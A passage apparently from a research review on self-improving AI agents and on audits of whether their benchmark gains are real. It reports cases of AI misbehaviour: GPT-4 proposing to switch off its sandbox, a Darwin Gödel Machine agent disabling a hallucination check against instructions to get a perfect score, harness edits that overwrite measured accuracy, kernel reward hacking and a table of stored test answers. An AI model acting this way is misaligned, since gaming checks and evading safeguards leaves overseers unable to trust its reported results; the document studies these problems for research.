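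An anchor alone did not remove every bias. In a comparison system whose writers faced a fixed judge, an evolved reviewer accepted AI-written papers up to 1.9 times as often as papers by people. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected the AI-written papers that each displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of each kind and agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which nobody established. The method also penalizes a reviewer for accepting an AI-written paper even if the paper deserves acceptance.

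The task agents improved by most measures. Using GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting, the evolved coding agent passed 82.1% of unseen software tasks, compared with 75.0% for the system with a fixed evaluator. Pass-or-fail tests confirm that gain. For writing, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the evolved writer's papers and 21.8% of the comparison writer's, after searches of similar cost. Without the reviewer that the new system had evolved, the averages are 42% and 26%, so the writer's lead did not depend on that reviewer. For mathematical proofs, however, the evolved agent's lead over a human-designed pipeline disappeared without the grader that the system had evolved (4.03 against 4.08 out of 7).

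The anchor ties the evaluators' judgments to a human standard, but only for the kinds of work it contains. It also keeps the goal stable from outside, so the agents did not have to protect a goal or notice a conflict in one. The writers and provers have no anchor of their own, so the evidence that they improved comes from other models' judgments. No human reviewer read the generated papers.

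## Experiments in which a benchmark selects the changes

In these experiments, a rule keeps or rejects each change by comparing scores on tasks with known answers, so the agent does not have to recognize its own improvements. This avoids the problem that stopped GPT-4o, which could not tell its new prompts from its old ones. The experiments are also further from premise 2, because such a loop can remove a fault that the agent never noticed.

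### A program that rewrites itself

An early loop of this kind is the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called the improver. It takes a piece of code and a scoring function, asks a language model for better versions of the code, and returns the version with the highest score. The improver is itself code, so it can work on itself, provided that there is a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues used the average result an improver achieves on ordinary tasks:

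û(I) = average over tasks of u(I(u, s, L))

Here I is the improver, s is a first solution to a task, u scores solutions and L is the language model. In round t, the current improver writes its own replacement:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The improver can change how it searches and even how it picks among candidates. It cannot change the model or û.

The main task was a puzzle about strings of ones and zeros, in which a program has to work out a hidden rule from examples, some of them wrongly labeled. Over one to three rounds, the average score on new puzzles rose with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5. Only 3 of 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3%, even though its first improver started ahead of GPT-4's (65% against 61%). A third model, Mixtral, also got worse, but more slowly, because most of its edits were harmless, such as better documentation.

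GPT-3.5 often had reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. Some of its edits did little damage to a short solution but broke the improver, which then had to repair itself while broken. In other runs the loop settled on an improver that returned its input unchanged, so nothing improved after that. These runs are a small, real counterpart to Tětek and colleagues' imperfect agent, which hands control to a worse successor.

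Even GPT-4's runs did not improve at every round, since an improver that is better at puzzles need not be better at rewriting itself. But one of its improved improvers also worked on other tasks without further changes, raising the score on a set of logic problems from 21.2% to 75.1% and on a hard assignment problem from 20.6% to 22.1%. One early scoring function had a bug that let a program earn an "accuracy" of over 1,000%. GPT-4 also sometimes proposed switching off the sandbox around its code.

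### Keeping the failures

STOP keeps a single improver, so one bad round can spoil a run. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps almost every version. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with one coding agent, which had a frozen model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each of the 80 iterations has four steps:

1. The system draws a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
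2. A fixed procedure reads the parent's benchmark logs and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The copy attempts benchmark tasks, and enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The agent may edit anything in its own code, including its prompts, tools and workflow, but not the archive, the choice of parents, the tests or the model's weights. A child's score affects only how often it becomes a parent, so a child does not have to beat its own parent to survive.

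The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks it attempted, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole benchmark. Selecting agents on a small, noisy sample often produces a gap like this, because the winner's score reflects luck as well as ability.

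In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, the score fell below the parent's at iterations 4 and 56, so a rule that accepts only improvements would have ended the lineage at iteration 4. The changes that made the difference were ordinary engineering: viewing files by line, replacing a passage instead of a whole file, making several attempts at a task, and having a model choose among them. They also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search. It scored 59.5% with the evolved harness and 19.0% with the original.

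Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system. When the first agent did all the editing, gains came early and then tapered off. When the system kept only the latest working agent, a poor edit made the next improvement harder. Later agents therefore seem to have been better editors. This fits the system's underlying assumption that, because rewriting an agent is a coding task, an agent that codes better should also be better at improving agents.

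### Why a good agent may have poor descendants

An agent's own benchmark score only weakly predicts how well its descendants will score. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, compared each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. When they used scores as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, the correlation was 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot. For SICA, an earlier agent that edits its whole codebase, the correlations were 0.444 and 0.274. Squaring these correlations shows that an agent's own score accounts for at most a fifth of the variation in its best descendant's score.

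The mismatch could arise because some edits improve only one of the two abilities. Making the agent try each bug three times may raise its score without helping it to rewrite an agent, while improving its logs may help with rewriting but not raise the score. Noise also weakens any correlation between the two, since each score comes from a limited number of tasks.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's word for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The estimate is simply

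passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

Suppose an agent passes 4 of 10 tasks and its two children pass 7 and 8 of 10. The clade's estimate is 19/30, or 0.63. Another agent passes 6 of 10, but its children pass 5 and 4, so its clade's estimate is 0.50. The first agent is the better parent even though it passes fewer tasks itself. The search draws parents at random, with odds that depend on these counts. It decides separately whether to create a new agent or test an existing one further, so a weak child does not use up a full set of tests.

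The clade estimate had correlations of 0.778 and 0.626 with the best later score, even though Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant. The search may have produced some of this correlation, because it gives more children to clades with high estimates, and a larger clade has more chances of containing a high scorer.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
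| First agent | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% |

These results were measured after 800 task evaluations, except SICA's on SWE-bench, where it broke down partway through. The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is two tasks out of 60. The saving in computing (517 processor-hours against 1,231) is more convincing, and so is a longer run on all 500 tasks, which raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The agent from that run also improved on unseen tasks from a related benchmark, from 34.8% to 40.1%.

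Wang and colleagues prove that a system with perfect knowledge of each clade's prospects could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters and that anyone can repeat a test under the same conditions. Schmidhuber's machine had to predict the consequences of a rewrite by itself. In Wang and colleagues' system, the search rule estimates each clade's prospects, and the agents only write the next edit, without information about their clades.

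### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit its second step, which proposes what to change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that step editable too. A hyperagent is one program that contains a task agent, which does the tasks, and a meta agent, which rewrites both agents. The archive and the trials work as before. The model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

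The change made no clear difference to coding. Over five runs, the median score on the Polyglot search tasks rose from 0.140 to 0.340, close to the earlier system's 0.380. Outside coding the difference was large:

| Method | Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | Designing rewards for a simulated robot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
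| The same, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the first meta agent kept fixed | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

These are median scores on held-out tests. The lead over the hand-adapted version is not statistically significant, so the experiment mostly shows that a hyperagent can make the adaptations an engineer would otherwise have to make. The first agent scored 0 on papers because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning to use the right one.

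Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the meta agent had become better at making improvements. They took hyperagents from the paper and robot runs and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent, so that it could rewrite the task agent but not itself, and ran it for 50 iterations. The median gain was 0.0 with the original meta agent and 0.630 with the transferred hyperagents. Transferring only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, so the benefit came mostly from the meta agent, which writes the changes.

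One hyperagent had written itself a tracker that recorded scores and compared recent versions with older ones. It had also started keeping notes on which versions did best, why the last change had failed and what to try next. Both probably helped. Gemini had no such record when it kept returning to the same four personas.

The early advantage of starting with a transferred hyperagent did not last. When Zhang and colleagues let the meta agent keep changing for 200 iterations, runs that began with a transferred hyperagent reached 0.640 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. The experience of earlier runs made improvement faster, but there is no good evidence that it raised the level at which improvement stops.

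### AIDE²: seven changes out of 99

The most thorough study of a single lineage is *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the company Weco AI. It describes AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent whose job is to improve other code. In the inner loop, this research agent receives a program and a budget in dollars, tries edits, sees a public score for each, and submits one solution. In the outer loop, another agent reads the research agent's code and past results and proposes a rewrite.

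The grade of a research agent a is the average private score of the solutions it hands in:

g(a) = (1/T) × Σ (private score on task t)

T is the number of tasks, which cover machine learning, algorithms for combinatorial puzzles, and the harnesses of other agents. The research agent never sees the private scores, so it gets no credit for a solution that only looks good on the public data. The outer loop keeps a rewrite if its grade is the highest so far. Each agent gets the same budget per task, so a higher grade cannot come from a larger budget.

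In eight days, AIDE² produced 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

Srikanth and colleagues then ran four agents on benchmarks that the search had not used. The table gives each mean score with its standard error, which measures how uncertain the mean is.

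| Agent | ALE-Bench (programming contests) | MLE-Bench (machine learning) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | FML-Bench (research code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| Step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| Step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Built by people | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

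Both evolved agents beat the first agent in every area tested. The final agent is clearly ahead of the human-built agent on programming contests, somewhat ahead on machine learning and level with it on research code. The earlier evolved agent, from step 47, has a higher mean than the final agent on machine learning and weather.

In the weather forecasting column, each agent made three attempts to improve the core of a physical forecasting model, although nothing in the search had involved weather or physics. On every attempt, both evolved agents arrived at the same family of changes and almost the same score. The first agent and the human-built one each found a comparable solution at most once, and their other attempts varied widely. With only one task and three attempts per agent, this shows that a rewritten harness can make an agent far more consistent, but not that it usually does.

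### What the rewrites changed

The first agent always worked on the candidate with the highest score and put its entire history into every prompt. The final agent divided its attempts among five strategies, such as a conservative edit or an aggressive rewrite. It mostly chose between them with a formula that favored strategies that had done well or had rarely been tried. Every five steps, it continued the best solution so far under a different strategy. It also summarized its history, which made a typical prompt about 50 times shorter by the end of a run on two of the benchmarks. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget buys more attempts.

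Some of the code does nothing. One rule penalizes scores that look like lucky outliers, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it over the held-out runs, it had never changed which solution the agent picked. They admit they don't know which parts of the final agent matter and which are leftovers. A change in what the agent favours could also survive without improving its performance.

Another change altered the evaluation itself. The scoring script for one task crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the loop repaired the broken evaluation when it could have exploited it. The repair seems legitimate, but it means that the first and last agents took slightly different tests on that task, so some of the rise from 0.703 to 0.778 may come from the patch. The four outside benchmarks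 don't have this problem.

### Less reward hacking

AIDE² selects agents by score, but it seems to have made them less prone to exploiting scores. Srikanth and colleagues gave the agents a new kind of work, speeding up kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. Each agent saw only how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into a program that trains a neural network and measured how much of the speedup remained. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but either lost over half of that gain in the training program or crashed.

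The first agent hacked in 21 of 38 cases (55%), the agent from step 47 in 15 (39%) and the final agent in 12 (32%). The human-built agent also hacked in 15. The same kernel can appear in more than one case, so the cases are not independent, and the difference of three between the step-47 agent and the final agent means little. The drop of nine from the first agent to the final one is harder to dismiss.

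The loop's design encouraged this property, although Srikanth and colleagues correctly say that the loop never explicitly optimized for it. The research agent works toward a public score, but the loop selects by a private one, so for 99 rounds the loop favoured agents whose solutions held up on unseen data. The final agent's prompt includes a reminder that a private test will decide the result and that robust solutions are preferable. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current agent on the public score. A loop that selected on that score would have accepted them, and might well have made reward hacking worse.

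An agent could also lower its hack rate by achieving less, because a kernel can count as a hack only if it is faster in isolation. And a kernel can lose its speedup in real use either because the agent exploited the test or because it made a mistake. The result therefore shows how well the agents' gains hold up, but is only indirect evidence of what the agents were trying to do.

### Whether the "self" improves itself

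In AIDE², a human-built agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all 99 rewrites of the research agent, which ran on the much cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The human-built agent stayed the same throughout, so "self-improvement" here means that one research agent repeatedly improved another of similar design.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this weak point in what they call the ignition test. They ran the outer loop six times for 50 steps, always starting from the evolved agent from step 47. That same agent wrote the rewrites in three runs, and the human-built agent wrote them in the other three. The two sets of runs ended almost level, averaging 0.780 and 0.782. Runs with the evolved agent writing the rewrites got close to their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent. This suggests that the evolved agent makes progress faster, but the runs varied too much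 to draw a firm conclusion from three of each. The test showed that an agent selected for other work could take over the rewriting without obvious harm.

The other systems come closer to modifying themselves, in different ways:

| System | What writes the change | What the change can reach | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The current improver | The improver, including how it picks among candidates | Model, scoring function |
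| Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines | An agent from the archive | That agent's own code | Model, tests, search rule |
| Hyperagents | The meta agent inside the program | The task agent and the meta agent | Model, tests and, in most runs, choice of parents |
| AIDE² | A separate agent | The research agent's code | The separate agent, models, acceptance rule |

Even the second row needs a qualification, because in two of the experiments one model chose the edits and a different model's performance was used to judge them, although the harness was rewriting itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet powered the agents while they edited their code, and OpenAI's o3-mini powered them while they took the tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine split the work similarly between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

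The last column matters most for the old argument. In these systems, an agent can propose a change for any reason, and the change spreads if the benchmark score rises. Any gain in coherence would therefore be evidence for Grace's second route, selection from outside, rather than for self-repair.

### How much is luck

AIDE² compares noisy grades, and a rewrite that gets a lucky grade becomes the agent that later rewrites build on. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that one such mistake can derail the rest of a run. A simple calculation shows how often luck alone could produce an acceptance. Suppose that none of the 99 rewrites made any difference, so that all 100 grades came from the same distribution. The k-th grade would then have a 1 in k chance of being the highest so far, and the expected number of accepted rewrites would be

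1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The difference between seven accepted changes and four is too small to prove much. Two further runs of AIDE² produced two and four accepted changes. The number of accepted changes is therefore poor evidence of repeated improvement.

The timing of the accepted rewrites is better evidence. Lucky records come mostly at the start, when there are few grades to beat. Luck alone would produce about 1.3 records from step 28 onwards, but AIDE² accepted five rewrites in that period. Together with the gains on outside benchmarks, this makes it very likely that the lineage improved. It doesn't show that all seven changes helped, because the average accepted rewrite raised the grade by about 0.011, and Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise.

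As in Stroganov's runs, a rewrite selected because of a lucky score can still change the agent in other ways. Both AIDE² and the Huxley-Gödel Machine run repeated tests, which make such selections rarer.

### An optimizer that made itself worse

With less data, performance can get worse over iterations. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a system that rewrites the prompt a language model uses to look for symptoms in doctors' notes. The researchers gave Pythia 200 notes to learn from and kept another 200 for testing. In each iteration, Llama 3.1 70B classified the notes, explained its mistakes, and used the explanations to revise the prompt. The revision aimed to find more cases if the system had missed too many, or to reduce false alarms if it had raised too many.

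The scores below are F1 scores on the test notes. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of flagged notes that are real cases, and a perfect score is 1.

| Symptom | Share of notes | F1, iteration 1 | F1, iteration 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 |

The system ended up worse at detecting each symptom than it was at the start. For brain fog, the share of cases it found swung between all and none, as each correction overshot in the opposite direction from the last. Cagan and colleagues call this optimization instability. At iterations 3 and 6, the system found no cases but was still right about at least 95% of the notes, because almost no patient had the symptom.

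The researchers say that the damage is worse for rarer symptoms, but their figures only partly support this. The score for shortness of breath, the most common of the three symptoms, fell by 45%, while the score for chest pain fell by 17%. Brain fog appears in only 3% of the 200 notes, or six notes, so a single patient changes the share of cases found by about 17 percentage points. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents the instability as a property of autonomous optimization under common conditions, but one model, three symptoms and seven iterations are not enough to establish that.

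Cagan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a guiding agent that redirected the search whenever results stopped improving. For brain fog, this produced the best score on the learning notes (0.47) but a score of zero on the test notes. The second remedy let all seven iterations finish and then picked the prompt with the best score on the learning notes. This avoided the collapse, but for all three symptoms it picked the prompt from iteration 1 and so discarded all the later changes.

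### Whether evolving a harness beats trying again

Evolving a harness takes many attempts at the benchmark, and more attempts alone can improve the result. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask whether the evolved harness adds anything beyond the effect of extra attempts. They gave several methods the same budget of five rounds on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. One method evolved a shared harness. Another, parallel sampling, made five separate attempts with the original harness and chose one.

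| Method | Success without access to the tests | Success with access to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five attempts, original harness | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Evolved harness | 67.4% | 69.7% |

These are averages over three models. The last column slightly disadvantages the evolved harness, which gets a single attempt, while in the second row the tests pick the best of five. When the tests could pick from all the attempts made during evolution, the figure rose to 79.0%, still below 82.0%. Without the tests, five rounds of evolution did slightly worse than leaving the harness alone.

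Evolving a harness could still be worthwhile if the harness helped on new tasks. To test this, Wang and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average was 63.2% both before and after the harness evolved. They conclude that the harness had acquired shortcuts for particular tasks.

This conflicts with AIDE², whose gains did carry over, but the two loops differ a lot. AIDE² had 99 proposals and ran each task several times, while this loop had five rounds and ran each task once. AIDE²'s tasks may also depend more on the harness. Wang and colleagues point out that on Terminal-Bench, an agent with a plain command line already solves most of the tasks its model is capable of solving, which leaves little for the harness to add.

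They found much larger gains in ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover. They compared agents that revised only their play with agents that could also rewrite their memory, skills and tools as they went. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score was 43.3 without this ability and 77.5 with it. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the averages were 21.1 and 38.2. These agents adapted to one game at a time, and nobody tested whether the tools they wrote for one game would help in another. Self-modification seems to help where the task is unfamiliar, feedback is plentiful and the original harness lacks something the agent needs.

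### Errors that repeat and errors that alternate

None of these studies splits errors into bias and variance, but several contain evidence about how consistent the agents became. The clearest case is the weather task in AIDE², where the spread of results fell. The spread also fell on programming contests, where the standard error went from 33 to 9, but it rose slightly on the other two benchmarks, so the four results don't show a trend. These figures also measure the spread of scores rather than of mistakes. An agent's scores can become steadier because it succeeds more consistently, whether or not its remaining mistakes all go in the same direction.

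Pythia shows that errors can be consistent within a single version of a prompt and still change across its lineage. Cagan and colleagues set the model to give its most likely answer every time, so a given prompt should produce the same mistakes on every run. By that measure, every version had nearly perfect error consistency. But the errors kept changing direction along the lineage, with one version missing real cases and a later one raising false alarms.

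A hyperagent's notes to itself show a similar swing. Version 55 accepted 25% of the papers it judged, which the hyperagent described as too harsh. Version 64 accepted 53%. Soon afterwards a version accepted 94%, and in the next entry the hyperagent planned to correct back toward rejection. An experimenter who measured any one of these versions would have found a strong, systematic bias that did not carry over to the next.

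To pursue a wrong objective steadily, successive versions of an agent would have to err in the same direction. Benchmark feedback tends to disrupt such errors, but only if the benchmark can detect them. A third of the final AIDE² agent's kernels still failed to match in real use the performance they had shown in isolation, and a loop that scored kernels only in isolation would have provided no feedback to correct this.

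### Preferences that nobody measured

The studies provide even less evidence on preference consistency, because none of them asked the successive agents to choose between pairs of outcomes. The materials for such a test exist. Zhang and colleagues have published the code and logs of their hyperagent runs, and AIDE²'s developers can still run its first agent, a middle one and the final one.

The code shows how an AIDE agent chooses which candidate solution to work on next at each step. The designers wrote the first agent to always choose the candidate with the highest score, so its choices fit a single ranking perfectly before the loop had changed anything. The final agent rotates among strategies, returns to those it has neglected, and on 30% of its steps picks a strategy at random, with higher probability for those that have scored well.

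A utility function fitted to these choices would show that the final agent is less consistent than the first, although it performs better. A search that always takes the best-looking option gets stuck on its first good idea, and the loop rewarded a rule that sometimes takes a different option. The final agent still chooses what to submit based on score, as people designed the first version to do. So in this lineage, only the choice of individual steps became less consistent.

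## Audits of whether the gains are real or exploit the score

Selecting an agent's changes by benchmark score usually raises the score. The agent may have become better at the work, but it may also be using more computation on each task, or an edit may exploit a weakness in the scoring. Several developers have published the code and logs of their runs, so other researchers can check the recorded changes.

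### Counting tampered changes

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) had a language model audit the published runs of five systems. For each iteration, the auditor compares the code before and after the change. It classifies every suspicious edit by the job it affects in the loop (running an agent, evaluating it, selecting versions, recording results, or passing material to later iterations) and by which of seven obligations it breaks. For instance, a record should match what happened, and a set of results should be complete.

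In the paper's opening example, a long and mostly harmless change includes two lines that overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the harness saves it. The edit affects recording and violates the obligation that a record match what it represents.

This definition of harness tampering does not depend on what the agent intended or whether the change helped it. This makes it usable because an auditor can compare two versions of a program but cannot infer a motive from them. It also includes accidental bugs. If an agent rewrites its logging code and accidentally drops the results of tasks that timed out, the edit is tampering because the results are incomplete, even if the agent's score falls. The audit therefore counts faults in how a system runs and measures itself, only some of which are attempts to cheat.

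| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

Only Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine contain agents that rewrite themselves. ADAS uses a fixed program to design new agents, AFlow searches for better workflows, and ScientistOne automates research and edits its working files but not its own harness.

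### Testing the auditor

Real changes don't come with labels showing which edits are tampering, so Wang and colleagues created test cases with known answers. They had GPT 5.6 Sol plant pairs of edits in recorded changes from three of the systems. Both edits in a pair went into the same place and appeared to serve the same purpose, but only one broke an obligation. An auditor then had to find the tampering among the other edits in the change.

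GPT 5.6 Luna, the auditor chosen for the real runs, found 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the planted harmless edits. Sol itself found 86.7% and wrongly flagged 9.3%, but cost about 31 times as much to run.

A false-positive rate of 6.3% sounds low, but it applies to each edit, and the published rates apply to whole iterations. If an iteration contains n harmless edits and the auditor judges each independently, the chance of at least one false flag is

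1 − (1 − 0.063)ⁿ

With ten edits, the figure is about 48%. About 15 harmless edits per iteration would produce the Darwin Gödel Machine's 63.1% without any tampering, about 20 would produce Hyperagents' 73.6%, and about 29 would produce ADAS's 84.6%. Wang and colleagues say that real changes often contain many edits across several files, but they give no average.

However, the planted harmless edits were designed to look like tampering, so ordinary edits should be easier to recognize as harmless. The auditor also judges a whole change in one reading, so its errors may not be independent. It missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so it probably missed some real cases too.

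Combining the two error rates shows how much depends on the missing average. If a share t of all edits is tampering, the auditor should flag a share

0.749t + 0.063(1 − t)

The Darwin Gödel Machine had 1.18 findings per iteration. If a typical iteration contained ten edits, about 8% of edits would be real cases, or 0.8 per iteration. If it contained 19, false alarms alone would account for all the findings. The ranking of the systems is also uncertain, because larger changes give the auditor more chances to be wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of the findings by hand, but the paper gives no error rate for them. The audit is useful for deciding where to look for tampering, but it is poor evidence of how common tampering is.

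### Faults that descendants inherit

Wang and colleagues also traced the ancestors of the best agent in each run and counted the findings it still carried. The final best agents carried 5.2 findings on average in Hyperagents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, compared with 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. ADAS's published records do not show which agent descended from which. In the two longest-running systems, some findings appeared in the first ten iterations and lasted until the runs ended, after 80 to 100 iterations.

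Inheritance alone could produce these numbers. A change in Hyperagents has 0.94 findings on average, so an agent with five or six changes in its ancestry would have about 5.2 if nothing removed them. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, three changes would be enough. If the auditor wrongly flags an edit at iteration 5, that false alarm also counts against every descendant that keeps the edit.

Selection may also have favoured tampered versions because they scored higher. Comparing findings per change in the best agents' ancestry with those in branches that died out would help test this, but Wang and colleagues do not report that comparison. Their result does show that faults can last. These loops have no step that finds and removes faults, so one that doesn't lower the score can stay indefinitely.

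### A perfect score from a disabled check

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the Darwin Gödel Machine, found one case of tampering in it themselves, without relying on an AI auditor. They had noticed that their model sometimes made up a tool call and its result instead of using the tool, so they ran the system for 150 iterations with a new score that rewarded agents for avoiding this. The harness added special markers to its records whenever an agent really used a tool, and the check treated any markers in the model's own text as evidence of an imitated tool call.

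One lineage reached 1.67 out of 2 with real improvements, such as detecting and removing invented tool calls. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications without solving the problem. Its harness had stopped recording the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check had nothing to detect.

It is hard to say whether this agent was trying to cheat. The developers had hidden the checking functions from it, and its code comments describe the edit as a move to a more structured record format. It may have disabled the check by accident, although it did disregard the instruction. The loop rewarded the edit either way. Zhang and colleagues add that such hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the checking functions, which suggests that some agents deliberately target checks they can see.

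The Darwin Gödel Machine also made real gains. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to select it. That is about twice the first agent's score and close to the result of searching on Polyglot directly. Much less of the gain transferred in the other direction. The best Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the first agent. An agent can have several faults and still be much better than its ancestor, so counting faults does not measure how much of a gain is real.

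### Dividing up a gain

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, measured this by disabling the suspicious parts of evolved harnesses. They compared four scores: S₀ for the original harness, S₁ for the evolved one, S₀′ for the original when it uses as much computation as the evolved one, and S₁′ for the evolved one without its shortcuts. The gain then splits into three parts:

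extra computation = S₀′ − S₀
shortcuts = S₁ − S₁′
remainder = S₁′ − S₀′

Suppose S₀ is 40, S₁ is 80, S₀′ is 50 and S₁′ is 60. Of the 40 points gained, 10 come from extra computation, 20 from shortcuts and 10 from something else. That last 10 is an upper limit on real improvement, because it may include undetected shortcuts.

Ding and colleagues applied this to three systems that evolve harnesses, with 11 models and four benchmarks. In the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. The shares varied widely between benchmarks. Shortcuts produced most of the gains on a mathematics quiz and nearly all of them in most runs of a simulated household. On SWE-bench, shortcuts contributed in only one of five cases. But in two of those five, the evolved harness did worse than the original on unseen tasks, so even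 when shortcuts and extra computation explain little of a gain, the agent may not have improved.

The quiz shows how a shortcut can pass a held-out test. Of the 35 questions that guided the search, 21 included the same general option, stating that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proved. This option was the right answer every time. All three systems found this pattern and built it into their harnesses, one as code and the others as written instructions. The held-out questions had the same pattern. With one evolved harness, a small model correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that included this option but only 22 of the 71 that did not.

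Some of the classifications are debatable. In the simulated household, the harness for the smallest model grew to 503 lines of rules and succeeded at every search task without ever calling the model. Ding and colleagues count its table of likely places for household objects as a shortcut because it exploits how the benchmark arranges its rooms, but a person looking for a tomato would also try the kitchen counter first. An AI analyst proposed each classification and a person reviewed it, so the 54% depends partly on how they distinguished shortcuts from skills.

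### Visible and hidden tests

Another way to detect exploitation is to compare the tests an agent can see with tests it cannot. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden ones combine the same features as a user would. The measure is simply

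gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores was larger for weaker models and longer programs. At the 90th percentile, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

In the most extreme case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. At one point in the run, it wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, it produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

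Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of its hidden ones, because the code for grouping results could not use columns created by another part of the program. Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap between the visible and hidden pass rates as reward hacking, but a programmer who honestly tried to connect the features and failed would leave the same gap. When they added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for one database task but grew by 25 points for the compiler task. This suggests that some agents could connect the features but had lacked feedback, while others could not connect them even with it.

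In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues include an earlier study that found much higher rates on smaller tasks. Three models worked for up to 100 steps on 43 graphics-chip programs from KernelBench and 10 contest problems from ALE-Bench. The visible score improved but the hidden one did not in 73.8% of the KernelBench optimizations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones. On KernelBench, the measured gap between visible and real success grew from 26.4% of tasks after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

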